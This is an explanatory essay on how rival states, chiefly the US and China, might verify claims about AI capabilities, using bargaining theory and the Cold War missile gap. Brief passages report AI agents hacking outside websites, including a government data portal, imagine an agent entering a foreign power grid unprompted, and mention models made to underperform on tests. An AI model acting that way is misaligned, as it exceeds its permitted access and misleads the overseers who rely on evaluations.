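# Verifying AI capability claims between rival states

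## Capability claims in AI talks between rival states

When governments negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI), each makes capability claims, which are statements about what its systems can do, what they cannot do, and what it has refrained from building. These claims serve the same purpose as declared numbers of missiles and warheads did in nuclear arms control, since an agreement to limit a capability means little unless each side has some idea of what the other has. Usually only one side can examine the system, and that side has reasons to distort the truth. Verification means checking such claims against evidence that a rival could accept.

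The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the main case. Their governments opened a formal dialogue on AI in 2026, and by November a US official had reported an understanding between their presidents about its military use.

### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities mostly from training. The developer sets up a very large network of simple mathematical operations and feeds it text, computer code and images. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to improve its output. The weights fit in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. Because copying takes only minutes, copies of a model are harder for an inspector to count than missiles, each of which has to be built in a factory.

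Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Running the model also takes compute, and more of it often improves results on hard problems. A state's AI capability therefore depends on its chips as well as its model weights.

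In a capability evaluation, a tester gives an AI model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the error in a laboratory protocol, and scores the results. The score depends partly on the tester's skill, because the same model may fail a task when given a plain instruction but succeed with a better instruction, software tools, or some further training. Specialists use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

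### Four kinds of claim

Some capability claims take the form "our system can do X." In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, treat that announcement as the turning point for the revival of US-China talks. They also report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, so an institution in Beijing that doubted the claim could not try the model for itself. A government could make the same kind of claim about a system in its own cyber command.

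*"Our system cannot do X."* A government might assure a rival that a model its companies have published cannot guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. This may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but refuses to use it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology, so the underlying ability was still there. Such safeguards are hard to keep in place once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can alter the model without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models have published weights.

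A state might declare that no laboratory on its territory has trained a model with more than an agreed amount of compute, or has handed more than an agreed share of its AI research over to AI systems. This claim covers the whole country, including secret projects.

States also make claims about what their rivals' AI systems can do. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks and said that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such claims are based on intelligence, traces left by attacks, or models the rival has published. The accused government may be unable to rebut a claim without revealing more than it wants to, or it may be content to let an exaggeration stand.

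The most important distinction for verification is between lower-bound and upper-bound claims. A lower-bound claim is that a system can do at least a stated thing, and one successful demonstration supports it. An upper-bound claim is that a system, or a whole country, can do no more than a stated thing, which no single demonstration can prove.

Let *c* be the best score a model could get on some task, with any prompt, tools, further training and amount of computing time. An honest test yields a score *s*, which can never be greater than *c*. A high score therefore proves that *c* is at least that high, but a low score proves very little, because the tester may have missed the right method or the developer may have arranged for the model to do badly. A country's capability on the task is the largest *c* among all its models, *C* = max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ). Demonstrating one model establishes a lower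 bound on *C*. Establishing an upper bound requires tests that come close to the true *c* of every model on the country's list, and a reason to believe that the list is complete.

A government could support a lower-bound claim with a staged demonstration, for instance by having human experts secretly do part of the work. But the rival can make this harder by setting conditions, such as choosing the task on the day. There is no such simple check for an upper-bound claim like "we have built nothing beyond X". This is awkward for diplomacy because agreements to hold back need upper bounds, while boasts and threats mostly need lower bounds.

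Claims of capability also differ from claims of intention. "Our drones cannot fire without an operator's command" describes a machine that an engineer with enough access could examine. "We will always keep an operator in command" is a statement of policy, which a state could follow for years with drones able to fire on their own, then drop in an afternoon. "We have not built such drones" counts as a capability claim here because it concerns past conduct, which may leave traces in factories, purchases and test ranges.

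In a crisis, a government may need to make both sorts of claim at once. Suppose an American AI agent, a model that carries out tasks online by itself, gets into a Chinese power company's network. Washington would want Beijing to believe that the agent could do this unprompted and that nobody had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Such a case is plausible, since OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal.

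### The US-China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

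Donald Trump and Xi restarted the process at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

US and Chinese trade teams held talks on AI in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Chinese state media announced the talks on 21 September in Zhang (2026), *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*. The summit then produced two commitments, which Berkowitz (2026) reported from the White House fact sheet in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The governments would hold a standing dialogue on risks and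 benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would open a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither commitment requires either government to limit anything. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Until they do, silence on the line could mean that nothing has happened, that the other government does not know about an incident, or that it does not count the event as one.

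Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Of everything announced in 2026, the exchange on testing comes closest to addressing capability claims, though a government can describe its testing methods without disclosing any results.

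Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain always under human control. It does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

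Also on 20 November, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a more specific point, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The article added that the two would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. For now, the public evidence for the understanding is one American official's account of a private conversation. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with that account but far from confirming it.

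The understanding is also a claim of intention, which would be hard to check even with a signed text. An inspector who found a human officer in the chain of command still wouldn't know whether the officer weighs the machine's recommendation or approves it by reflex. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clearly defined.

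聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, said that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the working-level dialogue and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. It counted September's talks, which Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led, as the first round. The November round is best treated as announced but not confirmed to have taken place. At the start of December, the two presidents were next due to hold their fourth meeting of the year, which The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described as days away. The two militaries had met in November, separately from the AI dialogue, to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea.

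### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit the dialogue to a regular exchange between technical experts about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test for these dangers before release and how they reduce them. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Above all, they argue that each side should adopt precautions because it thinks them wise, not as part of a negotiation or in return for a concession. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither president made his own restraint depend on the other's.

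A large advantage of this design is that it hardly needs verification. If a country tests its models for bioweapon risks because it fears terrorists, it has no reason to regret the tests if its rival turns out to have skipped them. The argument is weaker where restraint puts a country at a disadvantage to its rival. Liao also told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. A force that keeps humans in the loop may lose out if its opponent quietly removes them. The parallel approach is therefore a poor fit for human control of military decisions, the most ambitious item reported from the 2026 talks.

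Others would begin with a common understanding of the dangers. The researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite with approval, propose "a shared understanding of risk" and best practices as the dialogue's two topics. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Such a conversation would be useful for the incident channel, because two governments that define "incident" differently could mislead each other even while keeping their word.

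Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants more demanding agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He is not optimistic about reaching them soon. According to VOA, he thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. AFP quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The constraints McGuire wants would also require each side to make upper-bound claims that the other has grounds to believe.

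The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends building those grounds in advance. It was responding to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worry that AI systems will soon do most of the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress could then outrun human control. IFP finds that the letter gives too little justification and that the word "pacing" is vague. It proposes a conditional form of pacing, in which a company would shift computing power and staff to safer work if it crossed a set threshold for the riskiest kinds of automated research. The US government would use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines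 and prepare verification measures. At home, it would fund research on verification technology, including a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it.

Verification tools should be developed now because they take years to build, and a government that waits until it wants an agreement will have no way to verify one. Developing them doesn't commit any state to a limit. MacCarthy and Schonander would object less to the research than to raising it in the talks. They fear that discussing red lines will spoil an exchange that has yet to build any trust, and they would add such topics only after gradual confidence-building. A government could meet this concern by funding the tools now and keeping them off the dialogue's agenda for a few rounds. The drawback is that Beijing would have little reason to trust tools that its rival had designed alone.

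Rivalry would affect even the modest exchange. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials have defended the dialogue as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Officials in Beijing can read that defense too, which gives them a reason to choose carefully what their experts say in the talks.

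## Why rivals do not take each other's word about strength

Political scientists explain this kind of guardedness with a model of bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars recur even though they badly damage both sides. The two states would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or influence the war produces. A large part of his answer is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them.

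### The range of possible bargains

In Fearon's model two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, then, A gets *p* − *a* from a fight and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. Now let *x* be the share that A would receive in a settlement. A prefers settling if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B keeps 1 − *x*, and prefers settling if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any division in the range

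*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

to a fight. The range is *a* + *b* wide, so some acceptable bargain exists whenever conflict costs anything at all. (Fearon assumes that neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake.)

In AI talks, the prize might be a share of the world's advanced chips or the right to set the terms of a treaty. Conflict might mean war, sabotage, sanctions or an unrestrained race. The same arithmetic applies to all of these, but less damaging forms of conflict leave a narrower range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict, which makes it easier for them to fail to reach one.

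A little uncertainty is enough to make two rivals, A and B, miss a peaceful deal. Suppose A's probability of winning a conflict is *p* = 0.7 if it is strong and *p* = 0.4 if it is weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A knows whether it is strong, but B thinks the two cases are equally likely. A expects 0.6 from fighting if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and won't accept less than it expects. B can make one offer, and A either takes it or fights.

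| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.7 | A fights, B expects 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | A accepts, B keeps 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |

B does better on average with the low offer, so it makes that offer even though conflict follows half the time. It would switch to the safe offer only if it thought the chance of facing a strong A was above 60 per cent. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a more generous offer is more likely to keep the peace but leaves B with less when A accepts.

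If B could see A's strength, it would offer 0.6 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one. Nobody would fight, and B's average payoff would rise by 0.10 to 0.55. B gains this 0.10 because, when it can't see A's strength, the two sides fight half the time and lose a combined 0.2 in each conflict.

The model does not predict which disputes will end in conflict, because B makes the same offer to both kinds of A and the outcome depends on which kind it faces. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, concludes that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

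Two governments with the same information might still estimate *p* differently because the world is complicated. Fearon counts this as a limit on rationality and leaves it out of his theory. This kind of disagreement is harder to leave out for AI, because a developer may not know the best its own model can do, and nobody can say with much confidence how a given model would change the odds in a war.

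### Why a claim of strength carries no information

Suppose A can speak before B makes its offer. If B believed whatever it heard, it would offer 0.6 to an A that claimed to be strong and 0.3 to one that admitted to being weak. Weak A would then double its share by claiming strength. Since both kinds of A would make the same claim, B learns nothing from hearing it. B goes back to offering 0.3, so strong A still fights despite having told the truth, and the chance of conflict stays at one half.

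Economists call a rival's claims about its strength cheap talk when the rival gives up nothing by making them and the listener cannot check them. Fearon proves more generally that if an announcement has no effect on either side's payoffs, the listener makes the same demand whatever it hears, provided that it does not choose among demands at random.

On 21 July 1914, shortly before the First World War, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders gave it little weight because a Russia that meant to back down would have said the same thing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering" in St Petersburg.

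A rival has little reason to believe a government that claims its AI could shut down the rival's power grid, since a government without such a system would gain by saying the same. Reassuring claims have the same weakness, because a state that has secretly broken a limit on training compute will report that it has complied, just as a compliant state would. A claim can become more credible if a bluffing government would lose something by making it, as when a leader stakes a reputation on the claim or moves troops to back it up.

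### What talk can do when interests overlap

Cheap talk fails completely in the example because A always wants B to think it is strong. Talk can be more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are, as *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows. In its model, a sender knows some quantity and a receiver must act on it, but the sender would like a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose with full knowledge. In equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value.

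Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of a dangerous model, and Beijing tells Washington how serious the danger is on a scale from 0 to 1. Before hearing from Beijing, Washington thinks every value is equally likely. It sets its precautions at the average of the values it still considers possible after the message. Beijing wants precautions 0.1 higher than the danger calls for, perhaps because Chinese networks would suffer first.

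In a simple example, danger runs from 0 to 1, and Washington wants its precautions to match the danger while Beijing wants them 0.1 higher. Beijing would be tempted to inflate an exact figure, so it can't credibly give one, but it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. Washington then sets its precautions at 0.15 if Beijing says "below" and at 0.65 if it says "above". When the true danger is 0.25, Beijing would like precautions of 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. When the true danger is 0.35, Beijing would like 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, so it does best by truthfully saying "above". If Beijing wanted only 0.01 more than Washington, it could credibly distinguish as many as seven levels of danger. If it wanted 0.25 more, it could not credibly convey anything about the danger.

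When rivals' interests overlap, what they tell each other can be informative, but it may not be. If the listener expects the speaker's claims to carry no information, it will ignore them, and the speaker then has no reason to make them carefully.

The result gives some support to the narrow agenda that MacCarthy and Schonander propose for the US-China dialogue. Both governments want to keep terrorists from getting help with a bioweapon, so a warning from one to the other can convey some information, though probably in broad categories such as "serious" or "minor". Statements by the same officials about whose military AI is better would convey much less.

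### When a state prefers to look weak

States also understate their strength. A state that expects a treaty to freeze capabilities at their declared levels gains by declaring little and hiding the rest. A state may also hide its strength because it fears that a rival would attack to stop its advantage from growing, or because it has a weapon that works only if the rival hasn't prepared for it.

Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had reason to keep its strength secret. As Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia and knew more about how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered the compromise over Korea and Manchuria that Japan was seeking.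 But they had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them stop it.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) examines a more puzzling case from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 the United States was deciding whether to invade the North. China wanted to keep American troops out, and mobilising openly might have done so, but China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in secret. They had orders to hide by day and stand still if an aircraft passed over. In late November the American command thought that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced its 440,000 troops. General MacArthur attacked on the 24th, and a mass Chinese counterattack defeated his offensive.

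Slantchev argues that a strong state wants its opponent to believe two incompatible things. It wants to look strong during bargaining to get a better deal, but if bargaining fails, it wants to have looked weak so that the opponent is unprepared.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that B can pay 0.1 for extra forces after the talks break down. They are worth the money against a strong A, whose chance of winning they would cut from 0.7 to 0.5, but not against a weak A, whose chance would fall only from 0.4 to 0.35. B will pay if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above one in three. A strong A may therefore copy the modest demand of a weak one. It gets a worse deal if B accepts, but it keeps the advantage of surprise if B refuses. Slantchev concludes that when a state sends no costly signal of strength, its rival cannot safely assume that it is weak. He adds that democracies may be at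 a serious disadvantage in a crisis because they find it hard to conceal their resolve.

The Korean case is disputed. Some historians think China wanted to fight, which would explain its secrecy. Slantchev rejects this view, and his model does not depend on it.

Governments are likely to hide their cyberwarfare capabilities. A government whose AI has found flaws in a rival's software loses most of the benefit once the rival learns which flaws to fix. It could announce that it has such a system without giving details, but a government without one could make the same claim, so the rival would have little reason to believe it.

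### Two audiences for one claim

China in 1950 wanted both to impress and to surprise a single opponent, but a state may also want to deter one audience while reassuring another. In July 1914 Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly he was backing Austria against Serbia, because he feared that looking like the aggressor would lose him the support of Germany's Social Democrats and turn British opinion against him. According to Fearon, this kept him from asking London directly what it would do in a war and led him to feign interest in British proposals for mediation. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is a more recent example, with Iran to deter and United Nations weapons inspectors to reassure.

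Governments with advanced AI have several audiences and reasons to tell them different things. An American official who wants money from Congress has reason to say that China is close behind. In a negotiation, the same official would like Beijing to think the American lead is large, but not so large that Beijing considers drastic action. Companies add to the confusion because foreign militaries read the advertisements they write for customers and investors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that the analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

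A government can try telling each audience something different in private, but this works only until the audiences share what they were told. Speaking in public constrains the government somewhat, because every audience hears the same claim. If a boast would deter one rival but provoke another, a weak state that could not survive the provocation has good reason to keep quiet.

### The missile gap

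The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile strength in the late 1950s and misled the United States for several years, even though the US government was looking hard for the truth. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history written for the CIA, report that an agency paper in June 1959 accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

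American estimates of Soviet missile strength were far too high. In December 1957, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960. The February 1960 estimate projected between 140 and 200 launchers for mid-1961. Later analysis established that the Soviet Union had four at that time.

Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the reason Americans feared a missile gap. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) puts more weight on Soviet successes in testing and in space, and on American ignorance of what was happening across most of Soviet territory. The tests proved that Soviet engineers could build a working ICBM, which set a lower bound on Soviet capability. They did not prove Khrushchev's claim about numbers, but they made it sound more plausible. US analysts had no way to set an upper bound. In early 1960 they examined about 95 suspected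 launch locations and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force replied that the launchers must be somewhere the spy planes had not looked. This was hard to refute, and it became harder in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 and flights over their country ended.

Three months later the first successful Corona satellite returned usable photographs of the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev cared more about appearing to have a huge programme than about having one. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone would not have been enough. But from June 1961, better satellite pictures showed that launch sites for a new missile were still under construction.

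The new intelligence estimate of 21 September (in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961) lowered the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. It described how Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where launchers were most likely to be. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of ICBMs came only from a satellite mission late that year.

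The forecasts also improved with better evidence. The September estimate predicted between 75 and 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Soviet threat was still real, as the same document estimated that Moscow had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

The Air Force still dissented, saying that the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers. One of its reasons was that the Soviets' aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". It assumed that only a strong state would act so boldly, which is what a bluffing state wants its rivals to believe.

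### When both sides know the truth

Powell argues that seeing each other's strength would not always keep rivals safe, although the missile gap might suggest it would. Most models that attribute war to private information assume that fully informed states would never fight, and he thinks they get some important cases wrong as a result. During the 1930s, Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

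Powell's alternative is a commitment problem. Two states both know of a bargain they would prefer to war, but one will later have a reason to break it. This problem arises when power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount.

Suppose that A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize's value and give the winner all the rest from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.4 this year and will be 0.7 from next year, and both sides know it. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If B waits, A can demand as much as it would expect to get by fighting, which is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, leaving B with 0.44. Even if A gives up the entire prize this year, B does better by attacking now, as long as it values next year's prize at more than about 93 per cent of this year's.

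Both sides would do better with an even split every year than they can expect to do by fighting now. B would get 0.5 instead of 0.48, and A would get 0.5 instead of 0.32. But A could get 0.56 by fighting next year, so B cannot rely on A's promise to accept 0.5, even though neither side has lied or lacked any information.

For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, so the condition is met because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If A's chance rose only to 0.6, the left side would be 0.16, and B would wait.

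Fearon, who analysed preventive war in the same way, points out that a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. He adds that the rising state could avert such a war by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory used to compensate their neighbours.

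### If AI leads compound

Some forecasts for AI describe such a shift. Patell and Guest consider the possibility that the United States will develop AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country, because a small early lead might grow into a much larger one. This could happen if AI research became largely automated, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter fear. Even a country that stays exactly six months behind falls further behind in capability if each half-year brings more progress than the last.

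At the extreme, some writers expect AI to give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way by any means it chose and keep that position indefinitely. A rival that expected this might think a preventive attack worth even the risk of nuclear war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the race for superintelligent AI. It finds a significant risk of war and attributes it more to the commitment problem than to private information.

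Promises would be hard to believe in such a situation. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful. Its intentions could also change if the officials who made the promise left office, or if the prospect of dominance altered what they wanted.

There are good reasons to doubt that leads will compound so neatly. A follower can study what the leader publishes, hire its staff or steal its weights, all of which narrow the gap. Research also needs chips, electricity and experiments, which may limit how much AI can speed it up. Patell and Guest themselves call it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible. A state seeking one would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require meeting many difficult technical conditions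 at once. They add that rivals may expect to catch up eventually, and that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is.

Powell's condition depends on the odds of winning a conflict, not on the quality of anyone's models, which strengthens the case for doubt. Since Δ cannot be more than 1, the condition cannot hold if fighting would destroy half the prize or more. A nuclear war would surely destroy that much, unless AI had first made retaliation ineffective. Covert sabotage of data centres would destroy far less, so preventive sabotage looks like the more realistic danger.

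A rival's own doubts can also keep the peace. In the example, suppose B sees an even chance that A's strength will rise to 0.7 or stay at 0.4, and will learn which next year. Waiting then gives a patient B an average of 0.56 a year, compared with 0.48 for fighting now. B attacks only if it puts the chance of a rise above five-sixths. Washington could therefore put itself in more danger by proving to Beijing that its lead was real and about to grow, unless it could also prove that it would not use the lead to threaten China's survival.

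## How a state can make its own claim believable

A government can make its claims more credible without waiting for inspectors. It can send a costly signal, which is an action that a state would take if its claim were true but would find too burdensome if it were bluffing. It can also show evidence that a bluffing state could not produce. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little) includes costly signals and common interests among five explanations for why people listen to someone they know is trying to persuade them. Rivals share fewer interests than friends do, so they depend more on costly signals and evidence.

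### What a signal has to cost

A state can make its claim believable by sending a signal that is worth sending only if the claim is true. A state making a true claim must lose less by sending the signal than it gains if its rival believes the claim, and a pretender must lose more than it would gain.

In the earlier example, state A wins a conflict with state B with probability 0.7 if A is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. This time, the two states split equally what they save by not fighting, so A gets 0.7 if B thinks it is strong and 0.4 if B thinks it is weak. A strong A that B mistakes for a weak one would fight and expect 0.6, so it gains only 0.1 by convincing B of its strength. A weak A gains 0.3 by fooling B. A signal that reduces both kinds' payoffs by the same amount cannot work, because a weak A would accept a reduction three times as large as a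 strong A would. The signal must therefore reduce a weak A's payoff by at least three times as much as a strong A's.

Spending a lot of money is a poor way for a state to prove its AI capability. Performing a hard task on a day the rival chooses is better, because a state with a model that can do the task pays for some computing time, while a state without one has to secretly use a team of experts.

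*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to take on such costs. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands with a commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Leaders in Fearon's models never bluff with either signal. But *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties leaders' hands, because it costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. A large data centre is similar, since it is expensive and also adds to the capability that its owner is claiming.

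Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more kinds of signal. The four differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later actions change that cost.

| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **State pays now** | Sunk cost: building a military base in an ally's territory | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if the state does go to war |
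| **State pays later** | Instalment cost: maintaining the base | Tied hands: losing public support after breaking a promise |

In Quek's experiments, each of the four could make a signaller more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

### Signalling restraint

Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of signal to a possible US promise not to use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. In their games, state A is about to gain such a lead. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and state B then decides whether to attack at once. If B waits, A gets its lead and decides whether to exploit it. Each side loses *c* in an early war. An aggressive A would gain *V* from exploiting the lead, and a restrained A would gain nothing. Exploiting the lead would hurt B more than an early war would.

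Suppose *c* is 1 and *V* is 3. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 1 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would accept up to 4, because it avoids the war and also gets to exploit its lead. An aggressive state will therefore accept any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained state would, so B learns nothing from seeing A accept one.

Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they change what A will want to do later. If A would incur a penalty of 3 or more for exploiting its lead, even an aggressive A would gain nothing by doing so, and B can safely wait without knowing which kind of state it faces. Because the penalty makes both kinds behave alike, it doesn't reveal A's intentions, except in the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight immediately than either leave its lead unused or incur the penalty for using it.

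A large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefits, and a dominant United States could ignore foreign opinion. Patell and Guest suggest a reducible cost instead. The United States could place many AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. They admit that this is far outside normal security policy, and that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. They also describe a "power-shift problem", in which growing American wealth could make the loss trivial.

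The type-shift problem is that A's intentions may change. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gets its lead, and let *c* be B's loss from a war. B prefers to attack if *p* is greater than *c* divided by B's loss from exploitation. If exploitation would be ten times as bad for B as a war, B prefers to attack when *p* is above 10 per cent.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint looks difficult if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive lead and would want to abuse it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival doubts both points and modest reassurance might keep it from attacking. Their games don't include doubt about the lead, but it is easy to add. If B thinks A has only an even chance of gaining a decisive lead, the tolerable value of *p* in the example doubles to 20 per cent. They argue that governments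 should weigh restraint against other strategies, but don't claim it is the best one.

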